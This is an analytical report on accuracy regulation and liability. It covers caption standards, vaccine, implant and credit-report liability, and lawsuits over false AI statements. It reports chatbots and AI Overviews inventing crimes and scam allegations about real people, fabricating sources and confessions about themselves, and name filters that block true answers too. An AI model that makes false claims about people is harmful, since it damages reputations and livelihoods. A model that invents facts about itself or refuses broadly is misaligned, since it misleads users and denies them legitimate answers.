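TVO's scores averaged 99.35 over 18 segments in the year to November 2025, and the lowest was 98.70. AMI's *Annual closed captioning reports 2024-2025* (2025) gives an average of 99.37 for AMI-tv, though the channel broadcast its live programme for only one month of the reporting year.

TVO's results depend heavily on the new measure. In all 14 segments from December 2024 to June 2025, the captions contained less than 94% as many words as the speech, so all 14 would have failed the 2012 test. The captions may still have been better than those of 2014, but a pass under the NER model does not show that they were.

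Broadcasters also have considerable control over the reports. They choose the two programmes they check each month, though one must be news if they broadcast any, and the other must fairly represent their live output. The Captioning Group, another captioning company, asked for random selection to stop broadcasters picking their best programmes. The CRTC declined because nobody had reported problems. TVO's certified evaluator is on its own staff. But broadcasters must submit the videos, so the regulator or anyone else with access could check the scores. The CRTC's *Report on Accessibility 2024-2025* (2025) records no orders or violation notices that year for failing to remove barriers to accessible broadcasting.

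Automatic speech recognition has made the standard easier to meet. TVO previously used respeaking, in which a person repeats the programme's words clearly for software to transcribe. It switched to fully automatic captions during the year, and its reported scores rose from an average of 99.27 for the 14 segments up to June to 99.65 for four from October and November. The average deduction therefore fell by about half. The later captions also kept more of the speech, and three of the four might have kept enough words to pass even the 2012 test. The evidence is thin, because the later segments came from different programmes and TVO did not give the date of the switch.

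In 2019 the Miracle Channel, a small religious station in Alberta, belonged to a group of independent stations that asked for a minimum accuracy score of 97 for four years, because early tests suggested that automatic captions would struggle to reach 98. The CRTC refused. Miracle Channel (2025) reports that it now consistently meets 98 with automatic captions, using a list of difficult words and their pronunciations that it updates after each evaluation. The rule gave the station a reason to maintain that list, but it probably did little to improve the underlying speech recognition, which technology companies were developing for much larger markets.

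The CRTC has not extended the target to streaming services. In its *Regulatory policy for closed captioning provided by online streaming undertakings* (2026), it required captions on all their new original live programmes but set no accuracy rate, because the parties disagreed about both the measure and the target. It did require 100% accuracy for new original pre-recorded programmes, where captioners can correct errors before release. For programmes supplied by other companies, some services warned that a 100% requirement would lead them to offer fewer titles in Canada, and the CRTC set no accuracy rate.

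## Liability for vaccines, medical implants and credit reports

The rules on emergency calls and captions told companies in advance how accurate they had to be. Liability sets no such target, and a company learns what its mistakes cost from lawsuits, often years after making them. American companies have responded sometimes by improving the product and sometimes by giving it up.

### When liability encourages research

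The best-known evidence that liability can encourage research comes from Viscusi and Moore (1993). *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* compared large American manufacturers' expected liability insurance costs with their research spending as a share of sales from 1980 to 1984. At the sample's average liability cost, liability raised that share by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. It was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that firms were redesigning products to make them safer.

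The data compare different firms instead of following the same firms through a change in the law, so the causation could run the other way. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change also had high liability costs relative to sales, and accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate. He is much less enthusiastic about liability than the 15% figure might suggest, because more research does not always produce safer products or ones that buyers think are worth the price.

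A simple model from Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, shows why liability can encourage research at all. A firm earns b − rH from a product, where b is its profit before legal costs, r is the probability that the product injures someone, and H is the expected legal cost of an injury. The firm decides how hard to try to replace an old product, O, with a new one, N. Its best level of effort, measured as the chance of success it pays for, is

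effort = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H

A higher legal cost increases the effort if the new product is safer than the old one and reduces it if the new product is riskier.

The model assumes that the firm keeps selling the old product if the research fails. If the firm can withdraw it instead, research effort rises and then falls as liability increases. This happens, for example, if the old product has a profit of 0.3 and a risk of 0.3, and the new one would have a profit of 0.4 and a risk of 0.1.

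| Legal cost of an injury (H) | Net profit from old product | Net profit from new product | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | withdrawn | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | withdrawn | 0 | 0 |

Up to a legal cost of 1, liability reduces profit from the old product more than from the new one, so the firm has more reason to replace the old one. Above 1, the firm has already dropped the old product, and higher costs only make the new one less profitable. Viscusi and Moore found this pattern, and penalties for a chatbot's wrong answers have a similar effect when the model can abstain.

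Liability can also encourage research when it falls on a product's users. Some American states capped the damages for pain and suffering that patients could win from doctors. According to Galasso and Luo, patents for medical devices fell by 15% after a state introduced a cap, with the largest drop in fields where patients sued most often. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits probably wanted fewer devices that help them avoid mistakes. Holding hospitals liable for inaccurate chatbots might therefore do more good than fining oil refiners did for cellulosic fuel, but only if their demand for accuracy reached a company able to build a better model.

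### Vaccines

Vaccine makers in the 1980s faced liability costs well above the level that encourages research. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), lawyers class vaccines as "unavoidably unsafe products" because they are useful but can have unintended effects. Doctors give them to millions of healthy children, some of whom will fall ill soon afterwards for unrelated reasons.

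In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld an award against the drug company Wyeth to the family of a baby who had caught polio after receiving the company's live vaccine. Nobody had warned the parents of the risk. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a new swine flu vaccine, and Congress passed a law under which people who claimed injury would sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

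The worst crisis concerned DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Many parents believed that the whooping-cough component had caused brain damage in their children, and a 1982 television documentary spread the fear. According to the Supreme Court, DTP makers faced only nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses.

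The price private doctors paid for a dose rose from well under a dollar in the early 1980s to about $11 in 1986. Lederle set aside about $8 of that for liability.

Later research found no good evidence that DTP caused lasting brain damage, though it often caused fever and sometimes seizures, so the suits were a poor guide to what makers should fix. Japan began using a milder whooping-cough vaccine in 1981. American regulators approved it for boosters in 1991 and for infants in 1996, and it is hard to say whether the lawsuits hastened or delayed that change.

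In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which set up a no-fault scheme. Families apply to a federal court and do not have to show that the maker was careless. If a child developed a listed injury within a listed time after vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, and the Act capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000. Families could reject the result and sue the maker, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they could not sue over a vaccine's design. They could still sue over contaminated batches and some failures to warn.

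The scheme made vaccine makers' costs predictable enough for them to stay in business. It also removed most of the pressure that liability had put on them to design safer vaccines, leaving safety mainly to regulators. A similar fund for false statements by AI would need a list of harms that a court could safely presume they had caused. Such a list would be much harder to write than a list of reactions that appear within days of an injection.

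### Suppliers of implant materials

Vaccine makers at least designed the products that people sued over. In the 1990s, lawsuits drove away companies that had only sold raw materials.

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, and surgeons liked it, but the implants later began to break up and damage bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek a polymer used in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that patients filed 651 suits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40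 million, or over $61,000 per suit.

Suits over silicone breast implants hit other suppliers at around the same time. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning followed in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. Polymer suppliers had little to lose by leaving, since the implant market was worth only 0.005% as much to them as their other markets.

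Galasso and Luo model this decision too. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a price of p attracts a share 1 − p of them. If each sale carries an expected legal cost of l, the supplier's profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

The supplier's best price is (1 + l)/2, where l is the legal cost. With no legal cost, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells to half of the implant makers. With a legal cost of 0.5, it charges 0.75 and sells to a quarter of them. Once the legal cost reaches 1, any price that covered it would drive away every buyer, so the supplier leaves the market.

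To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others, although the two groups had followed similar trends before. Patents for polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. The loss of supplies is the most convincing explanation for the fall in implant patents. The scandals might also have put patients off implants or made implant makers afraid of being sued, but those fears should have affected foreign companies too. Implant patents by American firms fell even relative to those by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials abroad.

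The lawsuits therefore reduced innovation mostly at companies with no connection to Vitek. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they do not subtract the cost of any injuries those devices would have caused.

In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implant. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. The timing is consistent with the law having caused the recovery, but the comparison is too simple to prove it.

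### Lawsuits against the maker

Liability did less lasting damage when patients sued the company that had made the device. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of suits, which took about seven years on average, its chance of applying to the FDA to sell a new product of the same type fell by about 40%. Applications from other companies selling that type of product also fell, but by less. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, the sued companies' patenting did not slow, and the devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones.

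Part of the delay may come from the legal process. In some states, a patient's lawyer can use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, so defence lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a case. AI providers update their models every few months and could hardly stop doing so for seven years, but they might hesitate to announce that an update had fixed a particular kind of falsehood.

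Companies may also have reason not to measure their own faults. In an experiment by Viscusi, mock jurors imposed punitive damages on a company that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against its benefits, even though it used the same method and the same value for a human life as the federal road-safety agency. Jurors could react the same way to a provider that measured its model's error rate, judged it acceptable and released the model.

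Secrecy can also weaken liability. For two decades the FDA kept some reports of device failures in a database the public could not search. Galasso and Luo found that public access to such reports had a large effect on whether patients sued. Requiring AI providers to publish their error rates would probably strengthen liability, because people harmed by a false answer would have evidence that it was not an isolated mistake.

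### The duty of accuracy in credit reports

The closest older parallel to a chatbot's false statement about someone is an error in a credit report, since vaccines and implants injure people physically. Three American companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on how people borrow and repay. Lenders use these files, and scores based on them, to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Employers and landlords often consult them too.

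The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires these credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". In practice this standard is close to negligence, which is less strict than the phrase suggests. The Act sets no error rate, and a false report does not by itself make the bureau liable, because the duty concerns procedures.

People often don't know about false statements that harm them, so the Act also requires anyone who refuses a person credit or a job because of a credit report to tell them so, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. But an employer who rejects an applicant after asking a chatbot about them may never mention it.

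The FTC tested the accuracy of credit files in a study it sent to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people check their 2,968 credit reports and encouraged them to dispute errors that might affect their credit. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, then recalculated their scores. The table combines the FTC's results with exact counts from Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*.

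| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Had a score change of more than 25 points | – | about 5% |
| Had a score change of more than 100 points | – | 0.4% |

Four decades after the Act, about one person in five had an error that a bureau agreed to change, though most of these errors did little harm. The study has no earlier figure for comparison, so it cannot show how much the duty had improved accuracy. The study probably missed errors in people's favour, since people have little reason to dispute a missing debt.

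The error rate also depends on whether one counts people or reports, because the study checked about three reports for each person. About 5% of people had a score that changed by more than 25 points, but if each of them had the error in only one report, it affected less than 2% of reports. A law that set a maximum error rate of 3% would have to specify whether it meant people or reports.

### Removing records that might belong to someone else

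In 2015 the bureaus settled with more than 30 state attorneys general over alleged breaches of the Act. One problem involved public records, such as tax liens (the government's claims on the property of people who owe tax) and court judgments over unpaid debts. A bureau that matched a judgment to the wrong John Smith could damage the credit of someone who had never been sued. Chatbots can make the same mistake when they combine facts about two people with the same name.

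From July 2017, credit bureaus could include a public record only if it came with a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth, and they had to refresh it at least every 90 days. Courts often leave these details out of public files to protect privacy, so the bureaus could not easily add missing ones. All civil judgments and 49% of tax liens disappeared from credit reports that month, according to *Public Records* (Clarkberg and Kambara, 2018), a report from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending. The number of bankruptcies on credit reports barely changed because those records already included enough identifying details.

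By April 2018 the bureaus had also removed the remaining tax liens, according to a second CFPB report, *Public records, credit scores, and credit performance* (Brennecke, Clarkberg and Kambara, 2019). Other companies continued to sell information about judgments and liens, so lenders could still buy some of what the bureaus had removed.

The CFPB reports do not give the number of removed records that had been attached to the wrong person. If the share was 5%, for every 1,000 records removed, the bureaus corrected 50 files and deleted true information from 950. Removing the records would eliminate this kind of error without improving the matching, much as a model can eliminate its false answers by abstaining.

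About 6% of people had a judgment or lien on file before the change. Their average credit score was 577, which was 119 points below everyone else's. Clarkberg and Kambara found that these people's scores mostly stayed the same or rose by about 15 points. About 17% of them moved into a higher score band over the next three months, but that was only four percentage points more than in an average earlier quarter.

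Removing the records seems to have hurt lenders little. The records identified riskier borrowers. Between July 2018 and March 2019, 10.6% of people who had had a judgment or lien fell at least 90 days behind on a loan, compared with 3.7% of others. But the rest of the file already showed most of that risk, since 89% of those with a judgment or lien also had a seriously late payment on record. If the removal had made scores much less informative, the gap in default rates between people who lost a record and others in the same score band should have widened. Brennecke and colleagues found that it barely changed. They followed borrowers for only nine months, while most scoring models use 24, so they could have missed a small loss of accuracy.

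The change still affected who got credit. Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimated that losing a record made people with low scores 2.3 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 1.3 points more likely to have a car loan. Another version of the paper gives smaller increases of 1.2 and 0.5 points.

Some people who had never had a judgment or lien were worse off after 2017 because lenders could no longer tell them apart from similar borrowers with a court record. Credit shifted away from groups in which such records had been common and toward groups in which they had been rare. Fulford and Nagypál ruled out a large change in total lending, but their results show that withholding true information about some people can hurt others.

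### Insurance, exit and the power to fix the fault

Companies can manage liability more easily when they can insure against it, but insurers need to predict the losses. In the 1980s, insurers often could not. Viscusi recounts that payouts for injuries exceeded premiums, and that insurers raised their rates or sometimes refused cover. The National Academy of Engineering notes that insurance costs for some groups rose by several hundred percent within a few years. Vaccine makers got relief only when Congress spread the cost across every dose. Some suppliers of implant materials stayed in the market by making their customers promise to cover any losses and prove that they had enough insurance or other assets to do so, which small implant makers could not easily do. Credit bureaus were in a better position because their errors were frequent and mostly minor, which should make the total cost easier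 to predict.

Leaving cost most of these companies little. DuPont gave up almost no revenue. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four suits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device, then dropped it because it brought in only $11 million a year, according to Econlib. The credit bureaus kept their main business and removed only one kind of record. An AI provider could similarly block questions about named people or medicines and keep selling everything else.

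Improvement was most likely when the company under pressure could fix the fault itself. Galasso and Luo report in *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* that makers of medical scanners put much more effort into radiation safety after widely publicised radiation accidents. By contrast, DuPont could not redesign Vitek's implants, and the credit bureaus could not add birth dates to court files.

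A provider that runs its own chatbot is more like a scanner maker, because it can retrain the model or add a search tool. But many providers also sell access to their models to other businesses, including small companies that offer medical or legal advice. If such a company went bankrupt after a harmful answer, the people harmed would have the same reason to sue the provider as Vitek's patients had to sue DuPont. The provider might then refuse to supply companies that offer medical or legal services. Congress solved that problem for implants by exempting suppliers who had no part in the design, but the same exemption would make little sense for a provider whose own model produced the falsehood.

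## Lawsuits over false statements by chatbots and AI search

People whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime have mostly had to rely on older laws that protect reputation, whereas credit bureaus owe a duty of accuracy under a statute that Congress wrote for them. German courts have used such reputation laws to order AI providers to stop repeating particular falsehoods. In the United States, OpenAI won the best-known early case, and Google is still fighting others.

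### The Munich judgment

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to the shop's name. Searching for the two together produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam, connected the shop with other companies and gave readers advice on what to do. A search six days later produced similar text.

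The publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond had no connection with those companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher. On 2 February the publishers' lawyers complained to Google by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

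On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the disputed statements. Google had relied on earlier German rulings under which a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has to act only when someone points out an obvious violation.

The judges gave three reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews answered the question in new wording, with a structure that none of the linked pages had. More importantly, they contained claims that appeared on none of those pages, including the connection with the other companies. Finally, if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the claims.

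The judges also thought that the usual reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to overviews. A search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, but Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it. People also need search results to find their way around the internet, but can manage without overviews. The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. They refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

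According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), this kind of order does not depend on fault. The rule therefore resembles strict liability, except that Google had to stop making the statements rather than pay damages.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The judges compared those users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German law can hold a publisher responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if readers could learn the truth from the article inside. The overviews also made sense by themselves and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if users had to check every link.

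Google had to show that the factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation were true. It produced complaints from review sites, but the judges did not accept anonymous reviews as proof. They treated the claim about dubious business practices as an opinion. German law normally protects opinions strongly, but this one rested on a false connection. The judges also gave it less weight because an algorithm had generated it and it did not express anyone's conviction. They accepted that Google could invoke free speech and weighed this against the publishers' interests, so the trade magazine Security Management goes too far when it reports that the court denied AI statements any free-speech protection.

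Two of the publishers' claims failed. They objected to a statement that they worked with a debt-collection agency, but the judges did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. They also objected to the allegation that they sold subscriptions and collected payments unethically. Neither overview contained that allegation, and the judges would not ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves.

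Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, which is not limited to Germany. By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews had changed and contained a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The judges found this insufficient because Google had not signed a binding promise with a penalty attached and could not rule out that the old claims would return.

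A language model can't easily meet that condition because it can produce different text each time. If the false claim reappeared in one search out of 10,000, and people ran the search 5,000 times a year, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 39%. German courts fine a company only if it was at fault for the breach, so Google would not automatically have to pay. Google could also bring the risk close to zero, at almost no cost, by showing no overview for searches of the shop's name.

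Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). Its spokesperson said that the vast majority of AI Overviews give accurate information. That may well be true, but it is no defence under the Munich judgment, which concerned particular statements about two companies, not the feature's error rate.

### Other German rulings

In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, to stop repeating a false claim that public money funded the campaign group Campact. The court applied the law of personality rights, which protects reputation.

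The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle break competition law by unfairly obstructing a business. But according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court dismissed the case, brought by a surgeon, because the overview was not false.

Google won a trade-mark case in Berlin on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company had sued because AI Overviews named its perfumes and recommended cheaper imitations. As the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains, the court held that Google was not using the trade marks to advertise anything of its own. The overviews stayed close to the ordinary search results and linked each statement to a source.

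In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno argues that German courts are converging on direct responsibility for AI output. He cites the courts in Munich, Hamburg and Frankfurt, along with a May 2026 ruling in Hamm under unfair-competition law, but not the Berlin court. His argument is reasonable, but these courts applied different laws, and the Frankfurt court did not have to decide the legal consequences of a false overview. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may settle some of the disagreement.

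The Munich and Berlin rulings together give a provider a reason to keep its summaries close to their sources. This would improve AI Overviews, since Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of claims. But an accurate summary of a false web page is still false, so a provider might reduce its legal risk by making its system follow sources more closely without making it any better at telling which sources are right.

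### American defamation law

Under American law, defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. The victim generally also has to show that the defendant was at fault. Private people usually have to prove only negligence, but public figures, such as politicians and well-known activists, have to prove "actual malice". The Supreme Court defined actual malice in 1964 as knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, so it does not require spite.

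This rule protects journalists who make honest mistakes, but it is hard to apply to language models. When a chatbot invents a conviction, nobody at the company has read the sentence, so nobody there knows it is false. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argues that the test concerns the company's knowledge, not the AI's. In its view, a company that keeps publishing a falsehood after its managers and lawyers learn of it might meet the test. A victim who wants to sue therefore has good reason to complain to the company first.

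AI companies may also try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create.

The dispute is over who creates a chatbot's answer. A provider could argue that its model only "remixes" its training data, all of which came from other people. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail if the falsehood did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that human writers also rearrange words and phrases they have come across, and nobody thinks their sentences are therefore someone else's.

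The reply seems right for a hallucination, but it is less decisive when a chatbot accurately quotes a false statement from a real web page, because then the falsehood did come from someone else. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with Volokh, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Goldberg, a tort scholar, agrees that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation suits than traditional platforms, but thinks the companies' prospects are in some ways less grim than Volokh suggests.

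Courts have so far said little in defamation cases about whether Section 230 protects generative AI, partly because defendants have used other arguments. In *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson see courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI early in a case.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-news website, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. It then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit did not involve Walters. Riehl soon worked out that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

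Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits, and he knew it could make things up, which Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) also stresses. Walters also had not shown that the summary harmed him.

The judge also found no fault on OpenAI's part. The company had worked to reduce hallucinations and had warned users about them, and Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. He argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The judge rejected this argument because accepting it would have amounted to strict liability. As Judge Adams (2026) noted in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could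 have known that this answer would probably be false.

Walters had a weak case, since the only person who read the false accusation did not believe it for long. The decision also does not bind courts in other states. Its treatment of disclaimers could still matter a great deal if other judges follow it, because adding a warning costs a company much less than improving its model.

A disclaimer could even lead to more false answers. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the model answered only 60 and got 3 wrong when the penalty was nine times the benefit of a right answer. If a disclaimer defeated four out of five claims, the expected penalty would fall to 1.8 times the benefit. The model would then need only 64% confidence to answer, so it would answer 85 questions and get 10.5 wrong. The warning might lead users to check more answers, which would offset some of the harm, but the Munich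 judges doubted that people using AI Overviews do this.

### Starbuck v. Google

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has a stronger argument that Google had notice of false statements. He alleges that in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard falsely connected him with a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google's chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him. According to Starbuck, she wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation.

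Starbuck complained to Google's legal department twice more, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit, filed that October, lists 22 answers from Google's AI tools, dated from 14 August to mid-October. The answers included false claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. He alleges that the tools also invented sources. Google has not argued that any of the answers were true.

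In July 2026 Google failed to get Starbuck's defamation suit dismissed, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. Google had argued that Starbuck had not shown who read the answers, had not shown actual malice, and had not described any real damage. It did not rely on Section 230, and it accepted, for this motion only, that an AI answer can be defamatory.

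At this stage, Adams had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win. This test is unusually lenient, and federal courts apply a stricter one. Adams did not know what the two complaints to Google's lawyers contained, but she let the case continue because they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, and those people might have done nothing. She did not decide whether Google was liable.

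Google also cited *Walters* and pointed to its own disclaimers. Adams left the effect of the disclaimers for later because the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, whereas she had no evidence about which warnings users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

The weakest part of Starbuck's case relies on the chatbot's answers about itself. Separate answers included the claims that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people its executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the system unreliable and then rely on these answers. Adams called the theory of deliberate engineering "sensational" but refused to rule it out before the parties had gathered evidence. *Defamation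 by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) focuses on this theory as a way to prove actual malice.

The confessions are probably hallucinations too. A chatbot normally can't access records of what it told other users, and a leading question can easily prompt it to make up a precise number. Starbuck will need Google's internal records to show otherwise. Providers also have a new reason to stop models from inventing facts about themselves.

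The complaints sent before the 22 answers are better evidence, but they raise the question of what Google could have done in response. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could fix the problem, and Adams found no rule requiring him to. A newspaper can correct the article that someone complains about, but Starbuck's list includes many different invented claims, so suppressing one would not have prevented the next. The quickest reliable solution would have been to stop the tools from answering questions about him. If liability depends on what a company does after a complaint, companies therefore have a reason to block answers, even if judges want them to correct errors.

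### Wolf River and the newer American cases

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much clearer evidence of harm. Late in 2024 it noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but there was no such lawsuit, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

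Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and put its losses for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. Wolf River says its customers, unlike Riehl, believed what they read and acted on it. If the courts treat the company as a private plaintiff, it may need to prove only negligence, so the case could test how careful an AI provider has to be. So far the courts have dealt with where the case should be heard. Google tried to move it to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that Google had asked too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) and sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026).

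Two lawsuits from 2026 concern exaggeration instead of pure invention. Sergii Grybniak had settled a civil case with the SEC, the American financial regulator, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement involved negligence and a failure to register, neither of which requires fraudulent intent. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI and xAI's Grok nevertheless described him as a fraudster and continued after he complained. The article counts his suit and a related one as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts.

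Such cases may become more common as models rely more on web search. When a model overstates what a document says, part of its claim still comes from the document, which could make both the Section 230 argument and the argument about falsity harder to resolve. An earlier case, *Battle v. Microsoft*, falls between the two types because Microsoft's search engine had combined documents about two people with similar names.

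### What defendants changed

Some companies have corrected the answers that people complained about. Google replaced its false overview of Verlagshaus24 with a more useful one that warned readers about the confusion that had caused the error. That fixed one search, but Google did not show the court that its system had become better at telling companies apart. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, which could mean anything from a general upgrade to an adjustment for this search.

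Other companies have blocked their chatbots from writing certain names. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write some names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over ChatGPT's false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had complained about a false accusation of sexual harassment in ChatGPT's output. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for each name, but the obvious explanation in these two cases is that it wanted to avoid further complaints.

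A name filter is a crude form of abstention. It blocks true statements as well as false ones, and it affects everyone who shares the name. ChatGPT could not summarise one of Turley's articles if the summary included his name. It also would not write "David Mayer", a common name, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The credit bureaus similarly removed true information along with false when they deleted court records.

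Blocking a name can also fail. Before suing Google, Starbuck had complained that Meta's chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta stopped the chatbot from answering questions about him, but he said the accusation later reappeared in its voice feature. After he sued in April 2025, a Meta executive publicly apologised and acknowledged that the fix had not dealt with the underlying problem.

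Meta settled that August and took Starbuck on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The two sides said that Meta had made great progress on accuracy, but gave no figures. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* contrasts the settlement with Google's decision to fight. After a settlement, a chatbot may become more accurate, decline to answer more often, or do neither, and outsiders cannot tell which without test results. A settlement also produces no ruling that later plaintiffs could cite.

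In November 2025, Google removed its small model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could easily chat with it. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented a rape allegation against her. Google said that it had never intended the model for factual questions from consumers. The company was responding to a senator rather than a court, but her complaint came only a few days after Starbuck's lawsuit, which also covered Gemma. Developers could still use Gemma in their own software, and the removal did not make the model any more truthful.

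Disclaimers do not belong to any of these categories because they leave the model's answers unchanged, but they can help readers decide what to check. Most chatbots now carry a short notice that they can make mistakes, though companies had reasons other than lawsuits to add one. In the Munich case, users had to open a three-dot menu to find Google's further information about the overview. A warning next to the accusation would have been more useful, and might have weakened the judges' point that nothing in the text suggested it was unreliable.

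Insurers have responded by limiting their exposure. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes coverage for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a general business policy that usually covers libel. Claims Journal reported that interest in AI exclusions was growing by July.

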